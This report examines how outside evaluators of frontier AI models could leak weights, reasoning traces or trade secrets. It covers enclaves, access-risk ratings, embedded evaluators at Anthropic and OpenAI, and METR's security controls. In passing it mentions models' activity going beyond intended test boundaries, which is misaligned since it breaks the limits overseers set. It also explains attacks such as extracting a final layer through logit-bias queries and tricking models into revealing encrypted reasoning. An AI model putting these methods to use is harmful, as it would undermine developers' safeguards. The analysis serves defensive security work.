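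Mutual secrecy makes filtering harder. In Google's pilot, the company could not see the responses, so its staff could not check them for secrets or notice if an evaluator was misusing the model. This mattered little because the responses were text answers to a limited set of prompts. If the results came from the internals of an unreleased model, the developer would have to depend on a filter written in advance. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the evaluator's questions secret when the output is small and has a fixed format, and to let the developer examine any larger output.

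### Experiments that nobody can approve in advance

Research on a model's internals often starts without a clear plan. A researcher notices an odd pattern, changes the code and looks again. If each change took 28 minutes to approve, as in the 2024 pilot, approving 50 changes would take about 23 hours, with staff from both sides present throughout, and use up much of a one-week evaluation. A mock model helps evaluators find bugs, but it will not contain the odd pattern.

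The ICML paper's interface suggests a way around this. The two sides could approve a set of tools once, and evaluators could then combine them freely as long as the results passed the filter. Pour Demain's design includes tools for recording activations, changing them, computing gradients and studying which specialised parts of the model process an input. A fixed set would still exclude any method invented during the test. Evaluators could do their open-ended work on the developer's premises, or on an open-weight model, and use the enclave for the finished test.

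### Checking that it is the right model

An attestation can show which software ran, and a fingerprint of the weights can show which version of the model it used. Neither shows that the developer's customers get the same version. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer might have commercial reasons to submit one version for evaluation and sell another. If the code runs remotely without an enclave, a dishonest developer could make up the results.

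They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. *Attestable Audits* (2025) goes further with a prototype that runs a benchmark inside one of Amazon's enclaves and publishes signed results in a public registry, so that users can check whether an auditor has tested the model they are using. For that check to work, the developer must prove which model its public service runs, which probably means serving customers from protected hardware too. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for such a service as a way to protect users' data, the weights or both, so developers have other reasons to build much of what the check requires.

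A matching fingerprint for the weights would not prove that evaluators had tested the right system, because filters and instructions around a model also affect its behaviour. The GPT-5.5 safeguards that AISI could not properly test are an example. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an auditor with access to employees' accounts might detect a change of model by analysing its responses over time. Swapping the model would not make the weights easier to steal, but the developer would have accepted some risk of theft, however small, for a test of the wrong system.

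## What each kind of access can leak

Evaluators who send queries, read activations or work in the developer's office could each leak something different. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues presented the Access–Risk Matrix, a table that rates how much each type of access helps with each kind of attack.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

RUSI held three online workshops between October and December 2025 with evaluators, developers, cybersecurity specialists and policy experts, who also commented on drafts. The workshops covered only evaluation companies and independent researchers testing closed models, and left out government regulators and law enforcement. Google supported the project and has to decide how much access to give evaluators of its own models.

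A "high" rating means the access is a main mechanism of the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps meaningfully, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited. Two of the eight columns relate most directly to theft. *Model theft* covers both copying the weights and distillation. *Capability reconstruction* means learning enough about how the developer made a model to build a similar one.

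| What the evaluator can reach | Model theft | Capability reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to queries | Medium | Low |
| Its internals, to read | High | Medium |
| Its internals, to change | Medium | – |
| Training data | – | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium |
| The computers it runs on | Medium | Low |

A dash means Hurel and colleagues marked the combination as not applicable. They also rated access to a model's settings and to the tools connected to it, but not in these two columns.

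They consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest type of access overall, mainly because someone could plant a backdoor or remove the safety training, but they rate its theft risk as only medium. That rating makes sense for fine-tuning through an API, where the evaluator changes the model without seeing the weights. It seems low for someone who can rewrite the weights directly, since that person can often read them too.

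The ratings work well as a checklist. For example, a developer about to share training data can see that the data could help a rival rebuild the model, though it would not give anyone the model itself. The ratings can't show how likely a theft is, because they are based on expert judgement, public incidents and research papers, not on counts of attacks on evaluators. Hurel and colleagues call them "indicative rather than conclusive".

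Some of the ratings also cover very different situations. The "high" for reading internals applies both to someone who sees a few activations through a controlled interface and to someone who can open the weights file. The "medium" for querying seems too low for distillation, at least by the matrix's own definitions, since distilling a model requires its outputs, and it may be too high for copying the weights. It would also apply to any paying customer, so a developer can't use it to judge how much risk an evaluator adds.

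RUSI does not treat a "high" as a reason to refuse access. Hurel and colleagues recommend that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

### Could anyone copy the weights through text?

An evaluator who only sends queries poses little threat to the weights file, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, so that its weights fill 1 terabyte. One byte is a reasonable figure because *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports that large production models typically use 4 or 8 bits for each weight. An evaluator who draws 10 million tokens a day, at about 4 bytes of text each, receives 40 megabytes a day. At that rate, receiving 1 terabyte of text would take 25,000 days, or about 68 years.

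Even this estimate makes theft look easier than it is, because the model's answers don't contain its weights. Someone would first have to plant a program on the developer's servers that read the weights file and hid it in the answers. A token also carries less than 4 bytes of information. If the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000, as GPT-4 did, each token can carry at most 17 bits, or about 2 bytes, so the theft would take roughly twice as long.

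Other assumptions make it faster:

| Change to the assumptions | Time to receive enough data |
|---|---|
| None | 68 years |
| The developer stores weights at 4 bits each | 34 years |
| The thief uses ten accounts | 6.8 years |
| The useful part of the model is a tenth of the file | 6.8 years |
| Ten accounts, and a tenth of the file | 8 months |
| The evaluator receives one layer's raw activations instead of text | 6 days |

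The last row assumes that the model produces 8,192 numbers for each token in each layer, as the largest version of LLaMA did, at 2 bytes each. Ten million tokens a day would then yield 164 gigabytes per layer. Activations aren't weights either, and a thief would still need the hidden program. But raw activations contain thousands of times more data than text, so a limit on the number of queries would be a poor defence against someone who can take them home.

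### Stealing one layer through an API

A thief would not need the hidden program if they could work out the weights from the model's answers. Carlini and colleagues did this in 2024 for one layer of several OpenAI models, the first time an attack had extracted precise information of this kind from a commercial language model.

A language model's last layer turns a list of *h* internal numbers into a score for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary, by multiplying the list by an *l* × *h* matrix, **W**. The number *h*, the model's width, is much smaller than *l*. Each set of scores is therefore a mixture of the same *h* columns of **W**, however many prompts the attacker tries. If the attacker puts the scores from *n* prompts side by side in a matrix **Q**, then

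**Q** = **W** · **H**,

where **H** holds the internal numbers for each prompt. Once *n* exceeds *h*, further prompts add no new independent directions to **Q**, so counting the directions reveals the model's width. A standard method for breaking up a matrix then gives **W** itself, apart from an unknown *h* × *h* transformation.

OpenAI's API showed log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let users add a bias that made chosen tokens more likely. The attackers could reconstruct the scores for the whole vocabulary by pushing a few tokens at a time into the top five.

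"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes how researchers recovered the whole final weight matrix of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. The researchers also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that taking the final matrix would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but did not try. OpenAI had given permission for the experiment, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

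OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested, among other defenses, that developers stop users from combining the bias with log-probabilities, which would make the attack ten times as expensive.

The final matrix is a small part of a model. In the largest version of LLaMA, it would have about 262 million of the 65 billion parameters, or 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, and did not expect to steal an entire production model bit for bit.

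An evaluator with grey-box access may still be able to find a model's width, though customers no longer can. If the developer provides the full list of scores, the evaluator doesn't need the bias trick. Carlini and colleagues found the width of Pythia 1.4B, an open model as wide as babbage, from slightly more than 2,048 full lists, whereas babbage took up to 4 million queries. A developer that wants to hide its model's width should be careful about sharing full scores. The evaluator would learn a trade secret but would still be far from having a copy of the model.

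### Copying abilities instead of files

None of these limits applies to distillation, because a new model can learn from a relatively small number of good examples. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, one evaluator drawing 10 million tokens a day could have collected as much as DeepSeek did in a month:

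| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Tokens, at 2,000 each | Time for one evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 300 million | 30 days |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 1.9 years |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 26 billion | 7.1 years |

Anthropic says the companies focused on reasoning, coding and tool use. Some requests had Claude grade answers so that its grades could guide another model's training. DeepSeek's prompts also asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer.

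By mid-2026 the campaigns had become more technical. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort to extract the raw chain of thought, which OpenAI calls protected reasoning. Customers normally see only a summary of it. The API gives a customer's software the full chain of thought as an encrypted block, which the software sends back with the next request. The operators took a block from one conversation and got a model in another to reveal its contents without breaking the encryption.

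Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the campaign produced 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users during its peak on 24 and 25 July, though some requests may have failed. Independent researchers had found a similar weakness at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by giving a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker one, which wrote it out in plain text. Anthropic accused Moonshot of relaying almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, and of using the same kind of method to recover Claude's reasoning.

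The scale of this activity is easier to believe than some claims about who was behind it and how much they gained. Anthropic traced accounts through network addresses and request data, and says it is highly confident in the results. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking its attackers to Moonshot. The NSA, CISA and FBI go further than either company and call distillation the core of the Chinese firms' strategy. They say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot had denied creating K3 by distillation.

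China's government rejects the distillation accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company can't say exactly how large they were. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for export controls it already supported. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the American companies are themselves accused of training on other people's data without permission, which affects how much sympathy they deserve but not whether the copying took place.

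### What an evaluator's account adds

An evaluator's account adds very little to the access that people can already buy for ordinary distillation. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any the company banned. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign buyers also purchase conversation logs from legitimate accounts, which is much harder to stop.

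Evaluators often get a model before its release, but a head start of a week or two is worth little to a distiller. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Attacking an evaluator would have gained MiniMax a little time, but at a much greater risk of scandal.

A model without safeguards (a "helpful-only" version) is more valuable mainly to thieves who want a model that can plan cyberattacks or help with a pathogen, because the public version refuses many of the most useful requests on those subjects. Thieves who want to copy a model's ability to write ordinary software don't need the helpful-only version. The evaluator's transcripts may contain answers that the public version refuses to give, and these would be dangerous even if nobody trained a model on them.

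Refusals don't protect these abilities completely. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a student model, one trained on another model's output, may pick up offensive cyber skills from harmless coding and defensive work. If so, a patient distiller could get some of the dangerous abilities through an ordinary account, and the evaluator's version would mainly be a faster way to get them.

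The biggest difference between evaluators' access and customers' is raw reasoning. In the same work, OpenAI trained copies of one student model on different material. Some learned from what users can see, including final answers, summaries of reasoning and tool use, while others also received the exact reasoning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that students given the exact reasoning did better than those given summaries. OpenAI ran this study itself and has a commercial reason to keep the reasoning hidden, but the July campaign suggests that its rivals also think the reasoning is worth having.

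METR had access to raw reasoning when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so it didn't need replay tricks. That advantage was modest while those tricks worked. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attackers recovered protected reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra, but 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra, which had newer safeguards. If those rates applied separately to each attempt, an attacker would need an average of about two attempts per success against GPT-6 Astra and 500 against GPT-6.2 Astra. An evaluator's stored transcripts therefore become a better target as developers close the public routes to raw reasoning, much as an evaluator's copy of the weights matters more when the developer's own security is good.

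A short evaluation can produce a useful amount of this material. An evaluator who collected 10 million tokens a day would have 70 million after a week, or 14,000 records if each record of reasoning and its answer ran to 5,000 tokens. The July campaign sent only slightly more requests at its peak, and some of those failed. Much of an evaluator's material might be poor training data, because evaluators often ask the same question many times, but a thief could pick out the useful records.

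The developer may also find it hard to notice such a theft. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at a few abilities, but benchmarks also fit that pattern. If a developer exempts an evaluator from its detectors, an intruder using the evaluator's login gets the exemption too. Without an exemption, the developer's defenses may spoil the test. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so an evaluator flagged by mistake could be measuring a deliberately worsened model. The two sides could avoid most of this by agreeing in advance how many queries the evaluator will send and what they will cover, so that the developer can investigate anything else.

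There is no good public evidence that anyone has used a recognised evaluator's account for distillation. But Anthropic lists security research programmes, educational accounts and start-up schemes among the routes people most often exploit to set up fraudulent accounts, and it has tightened its checks on all three. Posing as a researcher is therefore an established method, though an impostor would probably find it harder to pass as METR or Apollo, because developers deal with those organisations directly.

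When evaluators only send queries, their old transcripts may be the most valuable thing to steal from them. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators have policies for storing, sending and retaining transcripts. Deleting them early would limit what a thief could take, but it would make the evaluator's results harder to check later.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Some of a developer's most valuable knowledge does not appear in the model's outputs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report published in July (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines how to protect the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a rival who learned a full year's improvements could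 get the same result with about a third of the computing power.

RAND's earlier study dealt with model weights, which a developer can secure as a file on a few servers, but algorithmic insights are spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal one. A kilobyte of code is a billionth of the size of a one-terabyte model, so an output limit that would delay the theft of the weights for decades would let the code out within seconds.

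The report lists 44 methods of attack in nine categories. Its experts rated human intelligence and other methods that don't involve hacking as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. One of the biggest risks is that employees accidentally reveal information in casual conversation, at a conference or at a social event. Even a hobbyist with almost no chance of stealing a well-guarded weights file could overhear an engineer talking in a bar.

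Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to match the five classes of attacker. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice, which many leading developers may already follow. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, a programme against insider threats and separate networks for different groups. ISL4 and ISL5 could require shielded rooms, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and some of these measures may be impossible without the government's help. The levels describe the measures protection would require, but each company decides which insights to protect. A company could reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at the second.

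An embedded evaluator is a greater threat to these insights than to the weights, because a developer can prevent someone from copying a file but not from remembering what they learned. The training data that OpenAI offered its assessors is especially sensitive. Hurel and colleagues rate it a high risk for capability reconstruction because the methods used to prepare the data and train the model show how to build another one.

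Six evaluators probably add little risk at a developer with loose rules, where many employees know the same things. They would add more at a developer that followed RAND's main advice, which is to divide insights into compartments so that few people know the whole of anything important. An evaluator reviewing a company's safety claims may need to look into several compartments, and could learn a combination of secrets that very few employees know.

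A large rival already has the chips, data and money to use stolen insights, so it may value a better training method more than a copy of this year's model. A criminal group would probably prefer the weights, which it could use immediately.

Developers can apply the same compartments to evaluators, as Anthropic does with its models' architecture. This works as long as the evaluation doesn't depend on the withheld information. For example, an evaluator testing whether a particular training method taught a model to hide its intentions can work without a copy of the weights but must know what the method was.

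## What private evaluators are given and how they protect it

An evaluator that works from its own office usually gets an API account and some confidential documents. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also received OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire about risk and a guide to setting up Codex, the company's programming tool. It worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published.

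The documents that evaluators receive can be more sensitive than the accounts they are given. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It draws on five passages that Anthropic kept out of the public version of the report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's staff have also spent three weeks at a time attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. METR says that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Reviews like these could make theft less likely, but until the developer fixes the faults, the reviewer's notes might also help an intruder avoid detection.

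In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Embedded evaluators see much more than remote ones do, but mostly on the developer's own equipment.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic would rather show this material to evaluators, who then publish their evidence and conclusions.

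Reuters reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they may dispute in public. Those in the third have similar publication rights and access much like an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

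The six METR staff use laptops and office space that Anthropic provides, and they can reach roughly the same internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (making models behave as intended). Anthropic can presumably monitor, update and lock the laptops, so a thief who broke into METR's own network would not automatically reach Anthropic's. Conversations are harder to control, because METR's staff can pick up valuable know-how from them without any file leaving the building.

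Reports differ on what METR cannot see. Reuters says that customer data, legally privileged material (such as confidential exchanges with lawyers) and model architecture are off limits. An earlier version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, says instead that Anthropic can cut these categories from METR's published assessments, as does UA.News. The French outlet Clubic supports the later version, saying that Anthropic withholds the architecture and explaining why. If the earlier version is right, six people who may later work with a rival know how Anthropic's models are built, and only a promise prevents them from sharing that information.

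### The four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November offer less, giving each of the four organisations what OpenAI thinks its task requires. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's description of each task, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details about Apollo. Several of the tasks concern reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts.

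| Assessor | What it studies | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine their developers' control | Relevant code and datasets, results of reinforcement-learning runs, queries to checkpoints |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Answers from that run's checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records |
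| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

The most detailed public terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, planned to start in early December and stay for six weeks. Its staff would have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but could not publish results about it. They could request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI would decide whether to grant it. Transluce would report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI must approve each embedded Transluce employee and can screen them for security, confidentiality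 or conflict-of-interest problems.

Apollo's access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo's staff can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, though they can suggest others. They cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

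Critics think these limits are too strict. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

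Keeping evaluators out of Slack is a reasonable precaution against leaks. Employees' messages are likely to contain unfinished ideas about training, most of them irrelevant to any one assessment, and an evaluator who read them could not be made to forget them. The list of approved employees is harder to justify as a defence against theft. It reduces the number of people who might accidentally reveal something, but if an unlisted employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with worrying information about the company might therefore say nothing.

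### Can embedded evaluators copy the weights?

The published terms for three of OpenAI's four assessors describe querying models and don't mention handing over the weights. Apollo can send queries to checkpoints, METR can sample from them, and Transluce can use a handful of models and read their raw reasoning. OpenAI supplies Transluce's devices and infrastructure, and its published protocols for all embedded assessors include a secure on-site environment. The three assessors' work doesn't seem to require a copy of the weights, and an assessor who wanted one would have to take it from OpenAI's own machines.

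Goodfire's access is less clear. The company specialises in interpretability, and OpenAI says its researchers will use Goodfire's software platform to analyse what happens inside models. Such software normally has to read a model's activations and often its weights. This would be white-box access to models whose weights are secret, which none of the enclave pilots attempted. If the platform runs entirely on OpenAI's servers and sends nothing out, the risk to the weights would be modest. If it sends raw activations to Goodfire's servers, Goodfire would receive thousands of times more data than an assessor who reads text answers. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the work, so Goodfire looks more like a contractor than an auditor, but the security problem is the same.

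Outside software also brings back some of the weakest-link problem. Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests on OpenAI's models. If a hacker had altered those tools, the hacker's code would run inside OpenAI without anyone at Transluce knowing, as in the SolarWinds hack. Company laptops don't prevent this, so OpenAI would have to inspect the tools or run them on a machine that cannot send data out.

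At Anthropic, the disagreement about architecture also affects whether METR could have the weights. A weights file shows the size and shape of every layer, so if Anthropic withheld its architecture from METR, it could not have given METR the file. If METR can see the architecture but may not publish it, that reassurance is lost. The comparison with Anthropic's risk assessors is still mildly reassuring, because they mainly question models and check evidence, and RAND's advice would keep most such employees away from the weights too.

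### Keeping secrets from rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have worried mostly about trade secrets in their negotiations with evaluators. Reuters reported in October that, according to two people familiar with the talks, both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, in case the findings revealed such secrets. As late as 5 October both were seeking strict editorial control, though Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

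Editorial control mainly guards against an honest evaluator revealing too much in a report. It does little to prevent theft, because a spy doesn't need to publish. It also creates a problem, because a fact about training can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, and somebody then has to decide whether readers may see it.

Two other measures under discussion would do more to stop people from carrying secrets away. One would have a developer's employees watch embedded evaluators as they work. An observer might notice somebody photographing a screen or opening files unrelated to the task, but could not tell what the person was memorising. The other would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

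METR shows why barring evaluators from working for two developers is difficult. It has six people at Anthropic and is one of OpenAI's four assessors. A ban that applied to whole organisations would have forced it to choose between them, and few other evaluators have comparable experience. A ban that applied only to individuals is more practical, but the six at Anthropic are more than a tenth of METR's full-time staff, who number fewer than 50 according to CNBC. The developers would still depend on METR to prevent colleagues from discussing the two rivals' secrets with each other.

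### OpenAI's dismissal of three employees

A developer's own staff can also reveal secrets to evaluators in conversations the company did not approve. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", a spokesperson told CNBC. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. All three worked on safety and had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, according to thezvi.

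Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared that the company would cut corners on safety if employees stopped talking to evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because an employee could sincerely want to help an evaluator and still send it something the company had a legitimate reason to protect. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, one would need to know what information the employees shared, whether the evaluators' agreements covered it, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches unrelated to safety. The statement CNBC quotes contains none of this information, and neither account mentions model weights.

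The dismissals probably made unauthorised sharing less likely, whatever the reason for them. They may also have made employees less willing to have the conversations that embedded evaluation is supposed to allow. A written rule on which subjects employees could discuss with METR or Apollo would give them less reason to stay silent or to share too much.

### METR's own controls

An evaluator's own security practices matter most when it works remotely and when its staff bring back what they learned at a developer's office. METR described its precautions in a February 2026 post, eight months before its staff began working inside Anthropic.

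METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", and puts the level in the names of documents and Slack channels. At the strictest level, only the researchers working directly on a non-public model may know about it, including which company made it and when it will be tested. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and call its developer the "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows the company. Only these researchers can query the model or see its answers, and they work on a secret copy of METR's testing code.

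Much of this is meant to prevent careless talk. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. It warns staff about meeting names shown on the displays outside its rooms, and about betting on public prediction markets where they might have inside knowledge. It also tells them not to confirm that METR lacks access to something, because somebody who asks about several models could work out by elimination what it does have. These are sensible defences against accidental leaks, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks to algorithmic insights. They would do less to stop a researcher who intended to sell a secret, although the limits on who knows what would at least reduce how much that person could give away.

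METR's technical controls are meant to keep intruders out. Staff can log in only with FIDO2, a standard that verifies users through a hardware key or a chip in their device, so a fake login page cannot trick them into giving away a reusable password. Most services also reject any device that METR has not approved. Researchers can reach a model only through a private network and then a proxy that checks their permission for every request. METR also restricts which programs can run on its computers and encrypts some sensitive documents so that only authorised machines can open them.

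A central system searches the logs from most of METR's platforms for signs of a stolen account or unusual access to data, and escalates any alert left unresolved for 12 hours. This helps METR investigate a theft but may be too slow to stop one. An evaluator that collected 10 million tokens a day would have about 280 megabytes of transcripts after a week, which a connection of 100 megabits per second could send in under half a minute. METR's limits on who can open the transcripts therefore matter more than its alerts.

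### What METR's SOC 2 report covers

METR says these measures contributed to its "SOC 2 Type I certification". Strictly, a SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion, not a certification. An independent firm compares an organisation's controls with criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria used always include security and can also include confidentiality, privacy and other matters. A Type I report covers whether suitable controls were in place on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

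METR's Type I report is therefore decent evidence that METR had sensible security controls and could show them to an outsider. It is not evidence that staff followed the rules for the rest of the year, or that the controls would stop a foreign intelligence service. The audited organisation also chooses which of its systems the report covers, and METR's post does not list them. A developer can usually ask to read the full report under a non-disclosure agreement, and should, because the certificate alone omits most of what the developer would want to know.

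RAND's levels make a stricter comparison, although they grade the protection of weights and METR appears to hold none:

| Matter | SL2 | SL3 | METR, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in | Internal network or VPN, with a hardware key | Hardened interfaces or an isolated network | VPN with FIDO2, from approved devices |
| Number of people | Relevant employees, with no fixed limit | At most 100, 50 or 20 | Only researchers on that evaluation |
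| Outside checks | An accredited firm reviews the system and tries to break in | An elite team attacks it with the design, code and an employee's login | Outside experts advise; tests and audits at least once a year |

On these points METR looks roughly like an SL2 organisation, and it limits access to each model more strictly than SL2 requires. But METR doesn't say in its post who carries out the yearly tests or how hard they try, so even the SL2 comparison is uncertain. Nothing in the post amounts to SL3. METR might be able to pay for the two dozen security staff that SL3 requires, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, and 24 specialists would cost $7.2 million a year at an assumed $300,000 each. That doesn't settle whether a small research group should spend so much on protecting API accounts and documents.

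The gap would still be a problem for a developer at SL3, which needs its suppliers to be as secure as it is. Embedding evaluators at the developer partly solves this. METR's team at Anthropic works behind Anthropic's defences, so METR needs its own SL3 network only if its staff take sensitive material back to their office.

A developer also can't judge other evaluators' controls by METR's. Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio and Transluce have different staff, tools and contracts, so the developer has to check each one. Good login controls don't keep a tested model inside its test environment. OpenAI (2026) reports that models' activity went beyond the intended boundaries at two outside testing partners.

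### A key outside the controls

Attackers found a gap in METR's controls in March 2026, about a month after the post. METR (2026) reports that they stole an API key for public models. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case.

According to The Stack, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal rented server, using an app that AI had largely written. The app had a "fail-open" fault, so it let people in when its security check failed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that the attackers used the stolen API key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits. The developer had supplied the credits free, so METR received no bill that would have shown the unusual use. Its researchers had also learned to ignore error messages because they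 saw so many spurious ones during large evaluations.

The private network and approved devices couldn't protect a key stored on someone's personal server. METR's separation of public and non-public models seems to have worked better, since the thieves got only what any paying customer could buy, though they got a lot of it. At an assumed average price of $25 per million tokens, $600,000 buys 24 billion tokens, nearly as many as the 26 billion estimated for MiniMax's campaign against Claude. That would be enough for a large distillation effort, whatever the attackers used the tokens for.

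The developer could have reduced the damage by setting a daily limit on the account and raising it only for planned tests, by accepting the key only from METR's network, or by asking METR about the unexpected traffic.

### Legal duties

Private evaluators' duty to protect what they receive comes mainly from their contracts and general laws, such as trade secret law. The contracts often set detailed rules for publication. Reuters saw one that barred an evaluator from putting confidential information in its report without the developer's consent.

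The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI affects evaluators only through the developers that sign it. Under the code, those developers should use outside evaluators who have appropriate information security and agree to protect any confidential information they need. This gives a developer a reason to ask about an evaluator's logins and storage, but leaves it considerable room to decide what is appropriate. One company might accept METR's SOC 2 report, while another might insist on testing METR's network.

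In the United States, Illinois has gone furthest towards compulsory audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that SB 315, a law signed in July, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 1 January 2028 and to publish summaries. Developers can currently reject an evaluator whose security they distrust, but under the Illinois law they will still have to hire someone. More outsiders will therefore probably see confidential material, and developers will have a stronger interest in agreeing on security standards for auditors.

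California may offer a way to enforce such an agreement. CNBC reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, also provides for such organisations. Under the original proposal, they would need a government licence. A registry or licence could require auditors to prove their security before they see anything, and the state could remove an auditor that lost a developer's secrets. But if the standard were close to SL3, an organisation the size of METR would struggle to meet it. Much of the work might then go to large accounting firms that can afford the security but know less about testing models.

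## Government institutes and regulators as holders of access

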